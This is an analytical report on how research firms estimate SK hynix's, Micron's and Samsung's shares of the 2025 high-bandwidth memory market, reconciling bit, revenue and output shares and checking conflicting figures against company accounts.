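# HBM market share estimates for 2025: SK hynix, Micron and Samsung

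## High-bandwidth memory, its makers and the ways to measure a share

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips placed beside a processor in the same package. DRAM is the standard working memory of computers, and in this form it can pass data to the processor far faster than ordinary memory modules can. The leading accelerators, chips built for AI computation, all use HBM. In 2025, SK hynix and Samsung Electronics of South Korea and Micron Technology of the United States made nearly all of it.

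Estimating how many accelerators the world can build, or how much each memory maker earns from AI, requires knowing how SK hynix, Micron and Samsung divide the HBM market. The companies do not publish their shares, so research firms estimate them. The best-known estimate, given in Counterpoint Research's *Samsung SK Hynix Rally on Partnership with OpenAI for Stargate Project*, is 62% for SK hynix, 21% for Micron and 17% for Samsung in the second quarter of 2025. These are shares of the memory capacity shipped, measured in bits. Shares of revenue or of memory produced are different, but all are called "market share".

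### What an HBM stack is

A die is a single piece of silicon with circuits on it. An HBM stack has several DRAM dies on top of a base die, a logic chip that connects the stack to the processor. Thousands of vertical connections called through-silicon vias (TSVs), which are electrodes in fine holes through the DRAM dies, link each layer to the next.

A stack is named for the number of DRAM dies it contains, so an "8-high" stack has eight. Each die in HBM3E, the main product of 2025, holds 3 gigabytes (GB), so an 8-high stack holds 24 GB and a 12-high stack holds 36 GB. When SK hynix (2024) announced volume production of the 12-high version, it said it had made each die 40% thinner to keep the stack the same height as before. The industry moved to 12-high stacks during 2025. Micron's *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report to US regulators, reports that they made up more than half of the company's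 HBM shipments in the quarter that ended in August.

HBM gets its speed from the width of its connection. An HBM3E stack has 1,024 data pins, and in SK hynix's version each pin carries 9.6 gigabits (Gb) per second, so one stack carries about 9,830 Gb, or 1,229 gigabytes (GB), per second. An ordinary circuit board has no room for so many wires, so manufacturers mount the stacks and the processor on an interposer, a thin layer with much denser wiring. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) explains that the stacks have to sit right at the processor's edge, and that only two of its four edges are free for them. Designers fit enough memory into that space by stacking it upward.

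HBM has gone through six generations. The figures below, from Ma and Patterson's *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026), are the maximums for each generation. Products often fall short of these maximums. For example, HBM3E allows 16 dies, but the stacks that sold in volume in 2025 had 8 or 12.

| Generation | Year introduced | Maximum DRAM dies per stack | Maximum capacity per stack (GB) | Bandwidth per stack (GB per second) | Example of an Nvidia GPU |
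|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 4 | 4 | 128 | none |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 8 | 8 | 307 | V100, 4 stacks |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 12 | 24 | 461 | A100, 5 stacks |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 12 | 24 | 819 | H100, 5 stacks |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 16 | 48 | 1,254 | B100, 8 stacks |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 16 | 64 | 2,048 | R100, 8 stacks |

### Why accelerators need it

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token, the processor has to read the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the key-value cache, a growing store of data about the text so far. It does little arithmetic with each number before it needs the next. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how this leaves the arithmetic units idle while they wait for memory.

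In an example from SK hynix, a GPU with four HBM3E stacks can read all 70 billion weights of Meta's Llama 3 70B model 35 times a second. The stacks deliver about 4,900 GB per second, and the weights take up 140 GB at two bytes each. If each token needs one full reading, a single user gets at most about 35 tokens a second, however fast the processor can calculate. Operators partly get around this limit by serving many users at once, so that one reading of the weights produces a token for each, but the processor must still read every user's cache separately.

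Memory has also improved more slowly than processors. Ma and Patterson, both at Google, compare Nvidia GPUs from 2012 and 2022 and find that arithmetic speed at 64-bit precision rose 80-fold while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Two chip companies, Cerebras and Groq, tried to do without HBM by filling their chips with SRAM, a faster but much bulkier kind of memory. Language models soon became too large for the SRAM, and both companies had to add external DRAM.

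### Why only three companies sold it in volume

Making HBM requires skill in making DRAM, which few companies have. In the second quarter of 2025, SK hynix, Samsung and Micron together had 94% of the whole DRAM market, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). The next largest, CXMT of China, had 4%.

HBM is also harder to make than other DRAM. The vertical connections take up room on the die. SK hynix's HBM3 stores 0.16 Gb per square millimetre, against 0.296 Gb for one of its ordinary DDR4 chips. Each added layer also raises the chance of a defect that ruins the stack. Patel and colleagues offer a simplified rule, in which the yield of a stack is the yield of one bond raised to the power of the number of bonds. If 99% of bonds succeed, 92% of 8-high stacks, which have eight bonds, are good (0.99^8), as are 89% of 12-high stacks (0.99^12). Real yields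 were much lower. The Taiwanese research firm TrendForce put the yield of HBM3E's TSV process at only 40% to 60% in *HBM Prices to Increase by 5–10% in 2025* (2024).

Chinese companies were trying to enter the HBM market. In August 2025, Patel and colleagues described CXMT as moving into mass production of 8-high HBM2, a generation that dates from 2016, and Huawei's manufacturing partners as still working at research scale. They also expected CXMT to have as much TSV capacity as Micron by the end of the year. Capacity does not show how much a company sells, however, and Counterpoint's HBM shares for the second, third and fourth quarters of 2025 add up to 100% with only the three established makers included.

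A company that makes HBM cannot sell it in volume to a large customer before qualification, in which the customer tests and approves one supplier's memory for one product. This takes months because the memory has to work inside the customer's package, and a supplier that falls short must change its process and send new samples, as Samsung did with HBM3E according to TrendForce's *2026 Global HBM* (2025). Even when it goes smoothly, the process can be slow. SK hynix sent out HBM3E samples in August 2023 and began mass production seven months later, in March 2024, according to TweakTown's *SK hynix supplies 'early' HBM4 samples*.

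### Why the shares are estimates, and who makes them

HBM market shares cannot be calculated by adding up the three sellers' accounts, because the companies do not publish HBM sales on a common basis. Micron reports HBM inside its Cloud Memory Business Unit, which had revenue of $13.52 billion in fiscal 2025 but also sells several other kinds of DRAM to large cloud companies. Its fiscal year ends around August 31, so its quarters do not line up with calendar quarters. For the two Korean companies, Counterpoint Research's *Samsung’s Q2 2025 Memory Performance Disappoints but Signals H2 Recovery* (2025) compares quarterly memory sales of 21.2 trillion won at Samsung and 21.8 trillion won at SK hynix, but those totals combine DRAM with NAND, the flash memory used for storage.

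HBM prices are also hard to find. According to the notes to Stanford's *Memory Prices*, HBM makers sell to accelerator companies under confidential contracts and there is no public spot market, so the HBM prices in that dataset are analysts' estimates.

Counterpoint sells a Memory Tracker, with regularly updated estimates in bits and revenue, and publishes some of the market shares for free. TrendForce sells a quarterly report on HBM alone. The contents page of its *HBM Industry Analysis* (2025) lists one entry for suppliers' output and the corresponding market shares, and another for their revenue shares. Analysts at investment banks and other financial firms forecast each company's HBM sales and prices for investors. In September 2025, S&P Global (2025) reported one such forecast, in which Micron's quarterly HBM revenue would rise more than sixfold to $2.1 billion. The companies' own reports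 are the most reliable evidence for what they cover, but they usually cover something broader than HBM.

### Bit share, revenue share and output share

These sources measure three different things. For any one supplier and period:

- Bit share = HBM bits the supplier shipped ÷ HBM bits all suppliers shipped
- Revenue share = the supplier's revenue from HBM ÷ all suppliers' revenue from HBM
- Output share = HBM bits the supplier produced ÷ HBM bits all suppliers produced

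Multiplying by 100 turns each into a percentage.

Bit share, also called shipment share, is the right measure for counting accelerators, because an accelerator's design fixes how much memory goes into it. A GPU with eight 24 GB stacks needs 192 GB, or 1,536 Gb, regardless of supplier or price. Counting stacks would be misleading. If two suppliers each ship a million HBM3E stacks, one all 8-high and the other all 12-high, each has half of the stacks, but their bit shares are 40% and 60%.

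Revenue share is the better guide to what HBM contributes to a supplier's earnings. In the second quarter of 2025, HBM3E still sold for more than four times the price of DDR5, the current standard DRAM, according to TrendForce figures in I-Connect007's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices*. A modest quantity of bits can therefore bring in a lot of revenue. However, a supplier that scraps many stacks can have a respectable revenue share and poor margins.

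Output share measures production, whether or not the output has been sold. A supplier that produces more than it ships builds up stock, so its output share can be higher than its bit share. Samsung in early 2025 is a plausible example. Counterpoint names restrictions on exports to China as one key reason Samsung's shipment share fell in the first half of the year. If production did not fall as quickly as shipments, the unsold stacks would count towards Samsung's output share but not its bit share.

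### Relative price

Revenue share and bit share together give an idea of what each supplier charges. A supplier's price per bit is its revenue divided by its bits, and the market's average price is total revenue divided by total bits. Dividing one share by the other gives the ratio of those two prices:

Relative price = revenue share ÷ bit share
= (supplier's revenue ÷ total revenue) ÷ (supplier's bits ÷ total bits)
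= (supplier's revenue ÷ supplier's bits) ÷ (total revenue ÷ total bits)
= supplier's price per bit ÷ average price per bit

A value of 1 means that the supplier earns the market average for each bit. With Counterpoint's shares for the second quarter of 2025, the results are:

| Supplier | Revenue share | Bit share | Relative price | Range that rounding allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | 64% | 62% | 1.03 | 1.02 to 1.05 |
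| Micron | 21% | 21% | 1.00 | 0.95 to 1.05 |
| Samsung | 15% | 17% | 0.88 | 0.83 to 0.94 |

The last column accounts for rounding, since Counterpoint publishes whole percentages. Samsung's 15% could be anything from 14.5% to 15.5%, and its 17% anything from 16.5% to 17.5%. The ratio could therefore be as low as 14.5 ÷ 17.5 = 0.83 or as high as 15.5 ÷ 16.5 = 0.94. If the underlying estimates are right, Samsung earned between 6% and 17% less per bit than the average.

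That condition is doubtful. If Samsung's true revenue and bit shares were both 16%, each estimate would be off by one percentage point and there would be no discount. The two sets of shares also come from different releases. Counterpoint published the bit shares in 2025, while the revenue shares above come from a table it updated in 2026, and it does revise its figures. The risk that revisions distort the comparison looks small here, because LaPedus, in *SK Hynix’ Lead Shrinks In DRAM, HBM*, quotes the same second-quarter revenue shares for Samsung and Micron from an earlier release.

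If Samsung did earn less per bit, its product mix may be the reason. Newer HBM generally costs more per bit. Ma and Patterson find that the price of a gigabyte of HBM rose 1.35-fold from 2023 to 2025, as taller stacks and denser dies made manufacturing harder, and TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2025) expected HBM4 to carry a premium over HBM3E for similar reasons. As a hypothetical example, if an older generation sold for $1.00 per Gb and HBM3E for $1.50, a supplier that shipped only HBM3E would earn $1.50 per Gb. One that shipped equal amounts of both would earn $1.25, or 17% less, even if the two suppliers charged the same price for each product.

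Samsung's position in early 2025 fits this explanation. It shipped much less high-priced HBM3E in the first quarter, after a redesign, according to TrendForce's analysis in I-Connect007's *DRAM Revenue Drops 5.5% in the First Quarter of 2025*. But Samsung may also have accepted lower prices for the same product. TrendForce had warned in 2024 that prices per gigabit could differ between suppliers, depending on how reliable they were and how much they could deliver. A relative price of 0.88 is consistent with either explanation or both. Distinguishing between them would require each supplier's shipments and prices by generation.

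## Counterpoint's figures for 2025 and how to read them

Counterpoint's estimates of HBM market share for 2025 appeared over more than a year in press releases, news reports and a table on the firm's website. Some are based on bits, others on revenue, and three were published with no stated basis. One of those three, a third-quarter split that Reuters' *Samsung Electronics says customers praised competitiveness of HBM4 chip* (2026) attributed to Counterpoint, conflicts with everything else the firm published about that quarter.

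| Quarter of 2025 | Basis | SK hynix | Micron | Samsung | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Not stated | 70% | – | – | 9 April 2025 |
| Second | Bits | 62% | 21% | 17% | 31 July and 24 September 2025 |
| Second | Revenue | 64% | 21% | 15% | 19 December 2025 |
| Third | Not stated | 58% | – | – | 29 October 2025 |
| Third | Revenue | 57% | 21% | 22% | 19 December 2025 |
| Third | Not stated (via Reuters) | 53% | 11% | 35% | 3 January 2026 |
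| Third | Revenue, revised | 56% | 21% | 23% | Table of September 2026 |
| Fourth | Revenue | 57% | 21% | 22% | Table of September 2026 |

Only the second quarter has a full split by both bits and revenue. Only the revenue shares, which start in that quarter, can be used to follow the market through the year. They show SK hynix losing eight percentage points between the second and third quarters, Samsung gaining eight, and Micron staying at 21% throughout.

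The first-quarter figure of 70% does not fit easily into that series. It comes from Counterpoint Research's *SK Hynix Takes Top Spot For First Time on Continued HBM Demand* (2025), which appeared nine days after the quarter ended, before SK hynix and Samsung had published their full results. It gave SK hynix 36% of DRAM revenue and 70% of HBM, but used the word "revenue" only for the DRAM share. If the 70% was also a revenue share, Samsung had less than 15% of HBM revenue that quarter. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Reclaims No. 2 Spot in Q3 HBM Market*, Samsung's third-quarter result put it ahead of Micron for the first time since the fourth quarter of 2024, so Micron must have had the larger part of the remaining 30% in the first quarter.

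### What Counterpoint discloses about its method

The shares come from the Memory Tracker, which Counterpoint Research describes as a spreadsheet organised by brand, application and type. Subscribers can presumably look up the basis of any figure in the table above, but other readers depend on whoever quoted the figure to state it.

Counterpoint has not published its sources for HBM, its margins of error or its policy on revisions. Its press releases end with a standard paragraph advertising its services, which mentions that its analysts deal with people from senior executives to marketing staff but does not explain how the firm counts memory.

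Comparing releases gives a rough idea of how much Counterpoint revises its figures. Counterpoint Research's *SK hynix Tops DRAM Market for Three Consecutive Quarters* (2025), dated 29 October, put SK hynix's share of third-quarter DRAM revenue at 35%. The December figure was 34%, and the 2026 table has 33%. SK hynix's HBM share for the same quarter went from 58% to 57% to 56%, if the 58% was a revenue share. These changes are small, but they are at least as large as some of the leads in Counterpoint's rankings. In October it had SK hynix one point ahead of Samsung in DRAM, and its table now has them level. In December it had Samsung one point ahead of Micron in HBM, a lead that made headlines in Korea.

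Micron's fiscal quarters end a month before calendar quarters. *3분기 글로벌 낸드 매출 역대 최대⋯삼성전자 1위* (권, 2026) reports that Counterpoint used Micron's June-to-August quarter in its NAND flash figures for the third quarter of 2026. If Counterpoint treats HBM the same way, its third-quarter figures compare June to August at Micron with July to September at Samsung and SK hynix. In a growing market, that makes Micron's share look slightly smaller than it is. If HBM sales were rising 20% a quarter, the one-month difference would turn a true share of 21% into about 20%.

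### Why Samsung's share fell and then recovered

Samsung's share of HBM bit shipments fell from 41% in the second quarter of 2024 to 17% a year later. Counterpoint Research partly blamed China export restrictions, which had closed off some of Samsung's sales channels, but did not name the rule. It was probably the control on HBM exports to China that the United States introduced in December 2024, which also covered memory made in South Korea.

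Counterpoint did not estimate how much of the 24-point fall came from China, and this cannot be worked out from the share alone. A supplier's share can drop because its own shipments fall or because its rivals' shipments grow. Suppose the market doubled over the year, from 100 units to 200. Samsung's shipments would have fallen only 17%, from 41 units to 34, and most of the lost share would reflect memory that SK hynix and Micron sold to other customers. Counterpoint analyst Jeongku Choi also pointed to this side of the problem, saying that Samsung needed more customers for HBM3E and had to pass Nvidia's quality tests.

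Choi also thought that Samsung's HBM sales had reached their lowest point in the first quarter and begun to recover in the second. The larger recovery came in the third, when Samsung's revenue share rose from 15% to 22% in the December figures. In the passage LaPedus quotes, Counterpoint credited "the strong performance of HBM3E" for what it called a slight increase. It did not suggest that the China restrictions had eased. Samsung seems to have recovered by selling a newer product to other buyers, and may not have regained its lost Chinese sales.

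### The conflicting figures for the third quarter

The Reuters report of January 2026 gave SK hynix 53%, Samsung 35% and Micron 11% for the third quarter of 2025. Two weeks earlier, Counterpoint had published a split of 57%, 22% and 21%. Reuters did not say what its figures measured.

These figures are very unlikely to be revenue shares. If they were, Samsung's share would have had to rise by 13 points in a fortnight and then fall back to the 23% in Counterpoint's 2026 table. Counterpoint's other traceable revisions are one or two points.

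The Reuters figures may be bit shares. If so, dividing the December revenue shares by them should give each supplier's price per bit relative to the market average.

| Supplier | Revenue share, third quarter | Share reported by Reuters | Implied relative price, third quarter | Relative price, second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | 57% | 53% | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Micron | 21% | 11% | 1.91 | 1.00 |
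| Samsung | 22% | 35% | 0.63 | 0.88 |

Micron would have earned about three times as much per bit as Samsung (1.91 ÷ 0.63), or between 2.7 and 3.4 times as much allowing for rounding. One quarter earlier, the ratio was 1.13. A difference in product mix could not plausibly produce that jump. Samsung was selling more HBM3E than before, which should have raised its average price. The gap is also far larger than the 1.35-fold rise that Ma and Patterson found in HBM's price per gigabyte over two years.

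A second test uses Samsung's shipments. SemiMedia's *Samsung reclaims DRAM lead as HBM shipments lift global memory market* (2025) cites the research firm ChinaFlashMarket for an 85% rise in Samsung's HBM shipments between the second and third quarters. Take the second-quarter market as 100 units, of which Samsung shipped 17:

Samsung's third-quarter shipments = 17 × 1.85 = 31.5 units
Total market, if that is 35% = 31.5 ÷ 0.35 = 90 units

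The whole market would have shrunk by about 10%. Rounding in the shares could put the decline anywhere from 6% to 14%, but could not eliminate it. SK hynix would have fallen from 62 units to 48, and Micron from 21 to 10, losing more than half of its shipments in three months. Counterpoint's October release, however, described SK hynix's HBM business as performing strongly in that quarter.

The December revenue shares pass the same test comfortably. If Samsung's HBM revenue also rose 85%, from 15 units to 27.8, its 22% share implies a market total of 126 units. The market would then have grown by about a quarter and SK hynix's HBM revenue by 12%, close to the 11% growth Counterpoint reported for SK hynix's total DRAM revenue.

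A weakness of this second test is that it combines estimates from two firms that do not always agree. For the same quarter, ChinaFlashMarket put Micron's share of DRAM revenue at 22.4% and Counterpoint put it at 26%. If ChinaFlashMarket underestimated Samsung's growth, Samsung could have reached a 35% bit share without the market shrinking. But in a market that grew by 20%, Samsung would have needed to ship 42 units, two and a half times as much as in the previous quarter, and Counterpoint would hardly have called that a slight increase. In *Samsung Reclaims Global Memory Market Top Spot in Q3 2025* (2025), published two weeks after the quarter ended, Counterpoint Research credited Samsung's recovery to ordinary DRAM and NAND and wrote that HBM had "remained subdued this year".

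Several explanations remain possible:

- **A different period.** Samsung's bit share was 41% in the second quarter of 2024, so 35% would look unremarkable for the third quarter of that year. Someone may have attached the wrong year to an older set of figures. Counterpoint's split for that quarter would confirm this or rule it out.
- **Output shares.** Samsung may have been making HBM that it had not yet sold. But this does not explain Micron's 11%. If Micron produced about as much as it shipped, and shipped about 21% of the market, total production would have been 1.9 times total shipments.
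- **Bit shares counted differently.** Counterpoint may have used another definition of HBM, or an early version of its data. The second-quarter bit shares would then not be comparable with them.
- **A mistake** somewhere between the tracker and the article.

No direct evidence supports any of these. For the third quarter, the revised revenue shares of 56% for SK hynix, 21% for Micron and 23% for Samsung are safer to use, because their basis is stated and Counterpoint still publishes them. They can be checked independently against Micron's reported HBM revenue. Counterpoint's October release put HBM at 40% of SK hynix's $13.7 billion in DRAM revenue, or about $5.5 billion. If that was 56% of the market, Micron's 21% was worth about $2.1 billion. If the Reuters split were a revenue split, Micron's 11% would have been worth only $1.1 billion.

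### How the two bases get mixed up

In a 2026 outlook on its newsroom site, SK hynix cited Counterpoint's estimates that it had 62% of HBM shipments in the second quarter of 2025 and 57% of HBM revenue in the third. It labels both figures correctly, but a hurried reader will see a five-point fall in share, even though the two figures measure different things. SK hynix's revenue share fell seven points between those quarters according to Counterpoint's original figures, and eight according to the revised ones. The change in its share of shipments, measured in bits, is unknown.

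Publications also drop labels when they repeat figures from one another. BusinessKorea's *Samsung's Share in HBM Market Projected to Surpass 30% in 2026* (2025) gave the second-quarter bit shares as shares of "the HBM market", added the two Korean companies together, and concluded that they produce eight out of ten HBMs, treating a share of bits shipped as a share of units produced. The combined share is 79% by both bits and revenue, so the missing label is easy to overlook, but Samsung's own share is 17% by bits and 15% by revenue.

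Forecasts can also be reported with the wrong year. SemiMedia's *Samsung set to capture over 30% of HBM market share in 2025* (2025) covered the same forecast two days later, but its first sentence gave the year for the 30% as 2026. The Reuters figure of 35% could have seemed to confirm the headline.

### The forecast that Samsung would pass 30%

Counterpoint made that forecast on 24 September 2025. It expected Samsung's share to exceed 30% in 2026, because major customers were about to approve Samsung's HBM3E and Samsung would then begin selling HBM4. BusinessKorea did not say what the 30% was a share of, but it was probably bits, because the figure appeared alongside the second-quarter bit shares. It is also unclear whether Counterpoint expected Samsung to pass 30% in a single quarter or over the whole year.

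The published results are revenue shares. In the first quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 58%, and Samsung and Micron had 21% each. In the second quarter, SK hynix fell to 50% and Micron to 18%, while Samsung rose to 33%. Jie (2026), in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*, links Samsung's increase to larger shipments of its newest HBM to big technology companies.

The full-year forecast was on track but not certain to be met. If the market were the same size in every quarter, Samsung would need to average just over 33% in the second half to finish above 30%. It would need slightly less if the market kept growing, because its weak first quarter would count for less. Samsung was more optimistic, telling investors in July that its HBM share could approach its share of all DRAM, which Counterpoint put at 38%.

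Whether Samsung also passed 30% of bits depends on prices. ICTbusiness' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26* reports that average HBM prices were lower in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier because HBM3E became cheaper and HBM4 arrived late. A company with more of the new product could have earned more per bit than its rivals. If Samsung's price was more than 10% above the market average, its 33% of revenue came from less than 30% of the bits (33 ÷ 1.10 = 30). Cheaper HBM3E, as well as lost volume, may partly explain the fall in SK hynix's revenue share from 64% to 50% over the year.

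By mid-November, Counterpoint had published its DRAM results for the third quarter of 2026 but not its HBM market shares, and the table from Counterpoint Research (2026) still ended at the second quarter. Citing the DRAM results, 凤凰网's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026) reports that HBM revenue had nearly doubled and that Counterpoint expected Samsung to become the largest HBM supplier in 2027.

The investment bank Bernstein estimated that Samsung had already overtaken SK hynix in third-quarter HBM revenue, with $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). Bernstein based its estimates on Korean export statistics, matching each company to the provinces where it makes or packages HBM. The method is sensitive to timing, since exports from SK hynix's provinces nearly doubled in September alone.

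Adding Bernstein's third-quarter estimate to the end of Counterpoint's series would be a mistake, because most of the apparent change of leader comes from switching estimators. Bernstein's growth rates, 33% for Samsung and 11% for SK hynix, imply second-quarter revenues of about $6.5 billion and $6.8 billion, which is almost a tie, whereas Counterpoint had SK hynix 17 points ahead in that quarter. If Counterpoint's second-quarter shares had grown at Bernstein's rates, SK hynix would still have led in the third quarter, by about 55 to 44 on a scale where the whole second-quarter market is 100.

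## How to check the figures against other estimates and company accounts

Estimates of HBM market share from different firms often look further apart than they are, because they cover different periods or measure different things. Four steps, taken in this order, separate those differences from real disagreement:

1. Match the period. Compare a quarter with the same quarter, and a year with the same year.
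2. Match the basis: bits shipped, revenue or output.
3. Separate forecasts from estimates of quarters that have already ended.
4. Test what remains against the companies' own accounts.

Research firms' estimates can agree closely when they cover the same period and measure share on the same basis. SK hynix's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), the prospectus for its share listing in the United States, cites IDC's estimate that SK hynix had 56.4% of HBM revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Counterpoint's estimate of SK hynix's revenue share for the same quarter is 58%.

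### Other estimates for 2025

Two forecasts from 2025 cover all three suppliers for the full year. S&P Global's *SK Hynix set to overtake Samsung as DRAM leader* (2025) gives Visible Alpha's consensus of analysts' forecasts for HBM revenue, which is $20.7 billion for SK hynix, $9.0 billion for Samsung and $6.6 billion for Micron. That works out to 57%, 25% and 18% of the $36.3 billion total. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Drives 27% of SK hynix Revenue in 1H25* (2025) gives a projection of 52.3% for SK hynix, 28.7% for Samsung and 19% for Micron. Yole Group put SK hynix at about 54% of both revenue and bits, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Memory Market Surges Beyond Expectations*.

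The last row of the table averages Counterpoint's quarterly revenue shares for a rough full-year comparison with these figures. The average uses two assumptions: that the market grew 20% a quarter, so later quarters count for more, and that SK hynix's 70% in the first quarter was a revenue share, with Micron at 16% and Samsung at 14%. Weighting all four quarters equally would lower Samsung's result by less than one point.

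| Estimate | Published | Period | Basis | SK hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible Alpha consensus | 27 May 2025 | 2025, forecast | Revenue | 57% | 25% | 18% |
| TrendForce | 18 August 2025 | 2025, forecast | Not stated | 52.3% | 28.7% | 19% |
| Yole Group | 2025 | 2025 | Revenue and bits | about 54% | – | – |
| Counterpoint | July and September 2025 | Second quarter | Bits | 62% | 17% | 21% |
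| Counterpoint, revised | September 2026 | Third quarter | Revenue | 56% | 23% | 21% |
| Counterpoint | September 2026 | Fourth quarter | Revenue | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| Average of Counterpoint's quarters | – | 2025 | Revenue | about 61% | about 19% | about 20% |

All of these estimates put SK hynix at more than half of the market, and those that cover Micron put it at 18% to 21%. They differ mainly on Samsung. Both full-year forecasts put it at a quarter of the market or more, while Counterpoint's quarterly figures average less than a fifth.

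### Why TrendForce and Counterpoint differ on Samsung

TrendForce's projection of 28.7% for Samsung is 11.7 points above Counterpoint's 17% for the second quarter. TrendForce's news desk, which works separately from the firm's researchers, reported the projection as a share of the global HBM market without explaining how TrendForce measured it. The researchers' HBM report covers shares of output and revenue, so the projection is probably one or the other. Output is a little more likely, because Samsung's apparently lower prices would have reduced its revenue share.

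**Period.** Samsung did better in the second half of the year than in the first. Counterpoint puts its revenue share at 15% in the second quarter and about 19% for the year. Its bit share was 17% in the second quarter, so if the full-year figure was also four points higher, it was about 21%.

**Basis.** If the projection was an output share, it also counted unsold stock. Suppose the three companies shipped 100 units in 2025, 21 of them from Samsung, and that only Samsung had stock left over, equal to 10% of what it made:

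Samsung's output = 21 ÷ 0.90 = 23.3 units
Total output = 79 + 23.3 = 102.3 units
Samsung's output share = 23.3 ÷ 102.3 = 22.8%

Unsold stock on that scale adds about two points. Differences in period and basis could explain about six of the 11.7 points without either firm being wrong. For unsold stock to explain the rest as well, Samsung would have had to leave about a third of its output for the year unsold. That is hard to believe, because Samsung said in October that demand for HBM was growing faster than supply.

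The remaining six points probably come from a forecast that did not come true, at least by Counterpoint's estimates. After such a weak first half, Samsung needed about 37% of the market in the second half to ship 28.7% of the year's bits. Yet TrendForce reported in the same article that Samsung was still struggling to get its 12-high HBM3E through Nvidia's tests.

A lasting difference in method is less likely to explain the gap, since TrendForce put Samsung at 41% for 2024 and Counterpoint put it at 41% of bits in the second quarter of that year. But if the projection was a share of revenue, unsold stock explains none of the gap, and the two firms were nearly ten points apart for the full year.

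TrendForce's later estimates would resolve much of this uncertainty. In October 2025, TrendForce raised its estimate of total HBM shipments for the year, and in November it expected Samsung's share to rebound. According to the summary of its February 2026 report, SK hynix still leads and Samsung is making the strongest recovery. The shares are in the full reports, which TrendForce sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Readers with access can compare the revenue shares in the February 2026 edition with the 61%, 19% and 20% calculated above, but should use the output shares only to estimate stock.

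### Checking the third quarter against Micron's accounts

Micron is the only one of the three companies to have given a dollar figure for its quarterly HBM sales in 2025. That figure can be used to check the third-quarter market shares that Counterpoint Research published in December. The check also uses SK hynix's DRAM revenue and the portion of it that came from HBM, both from Counterpoint's October release.

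SK hynix's HBM revenue = 40% × $13.7 billion = $5.5 billion
Whole HBM market = $5.5 billion ÷ 0.57 = $9.6 billion
Micron's HBM revenue = 21% × $9.6 billion = $2.0 billion
Samsung's HBM revenue = 22% × $9.6 billion = $2.1 billion

Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) put its HBM revenue at "nearly $2 billion" for the quarter that ended in August. Counterpoint's rounded figures imply between $1.9 billion and $2.1 billion, which is consistent with Micron's figure.

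The agreement supports only the ratio between Micron's share and SK hynix's, because the calculation multiplies SK hynix's revenue by 21 and divides by 57. The calculation doesn't use Samsung's share. If Samsung had 30% of the market, and the other two split the remaining 70% in the same proportion as before, SK hynix would have 51% and Micron 19%. The whole market would then be worth $10.7 billion, and Micron's part would still be $2.0 billion.

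The result also depends on the 40%, which is Counterpoint's estimate. Micron's revenue would be $1.8 billion at 35% and $2.3 billion at 45%. SK hynix does not publish the true figure, and even its US prospectus divides revenue only into DRAM, NAND flash and other products.

Other evidence suggests that 40% is about right. The Visible Alpha consensus put HBM at 42% of SK hynix's DRAM revenue for the year, and Culpium's *What SK Hynix's IPO Prospectus Doesn't Tell You* calculates around 40%. According to TrendForce's August article, SK hynix's half-year report shows that one customer, reportedly Nvidia, accounted for 10.89 trillion won of the company's 39.87 trillion won in revenue in the first half of 2025. DRAM made up 80% of SK hynix's revenue in the first quarter. If that held for the half-year, this customer's spending equaled about 34% of DRAM revenue. Nvidia buys other memory too, but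 if most of the money went on HBM, sales to other customers could easily bring HBM's share to 40%.

Estimates of the whole market provide another check. SK hynix's prospectus cites a Gartner estimate of $33 billion for HBM revenue in 2025. According to SK hynix, Bank of America forecast that the market would grow 58% to $54.6 billion in 2026, which implies about $34.6 billion for 2025. The Visible Alpha total is $36.3 billion. If the market was worth $9.6 billion in the third quarter and grew 20% a quarter, its annual total would be about $36 billion. If HBM had made up half of SK hynix's DRAM revenue, the same method would give about $45 billion, far above all three estimates. But the estimates vary too much to settle Samsung's share, because assuming Samsung had 30% of the third-quarter market would raise the annual total only to about $40 billion.

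### Micron's fiscal calendar

The one-month gap between Micron's quarter and the calendar quarter makes little difference to this check. If Micron's HBM sales were growing 20% a quarter, "nearly $2 billion" would become about $2.1 billion for July to September, which is still within the range that rounding allows.

For total DRAM revenue, the research firms do not seem to have used Micron's fiscal-quarter figure unchanged. Micron reported $9.0 billion for June to August, while TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025) gives it $10.65 billion for the third quarter. The research firm Omdia gave Micron 25.8% of a $40.3 billion market, or $10.4 billion, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix maintains lead in global DRAM market in Q3* (2025). Counterpoint's estimate of 26% gives Micron about the same revenue.

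Moving the quarter by a month would not explain so large a difference. Micron expected total revenue to rise about 11% in its next quarter, and at that rate its DRAM revenue for July to September would have been only $9.3 billion. The firms may have counted a later period or expected faster growth. ChinaFlashMarket's lower estimate of Micron's DRAM share, 22.4%, is close to what the reported $9.0 billion would give. Its disagreement with Counterpoint may therefore be more about which months to count than about how much Micron sold.

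Counterpoint does not appear to have adjusted its HBM figures in a similar way. Raising Micron's HBM revenue by the same percentage as its DRAM revenue would give about $2.3 billion, which is too high to fit the reconstruction.

Micron told investors on 23 September 2025 that its HBM share was on track to match its overall DRAM share in the third calendar quarter. TrendForce put Micron's DRAM share at 22.0% for the second quarter and 25.7% for the third. Counterpoint's 21% for Micron's HBM share is close to the second-quarter figure but almost five points below the third-quarter one. Micron spoke before the third quarter ended, so it probably had a figure nearer 22% in mind. It did not say whether it meant a share of HBM revenue or of bits.

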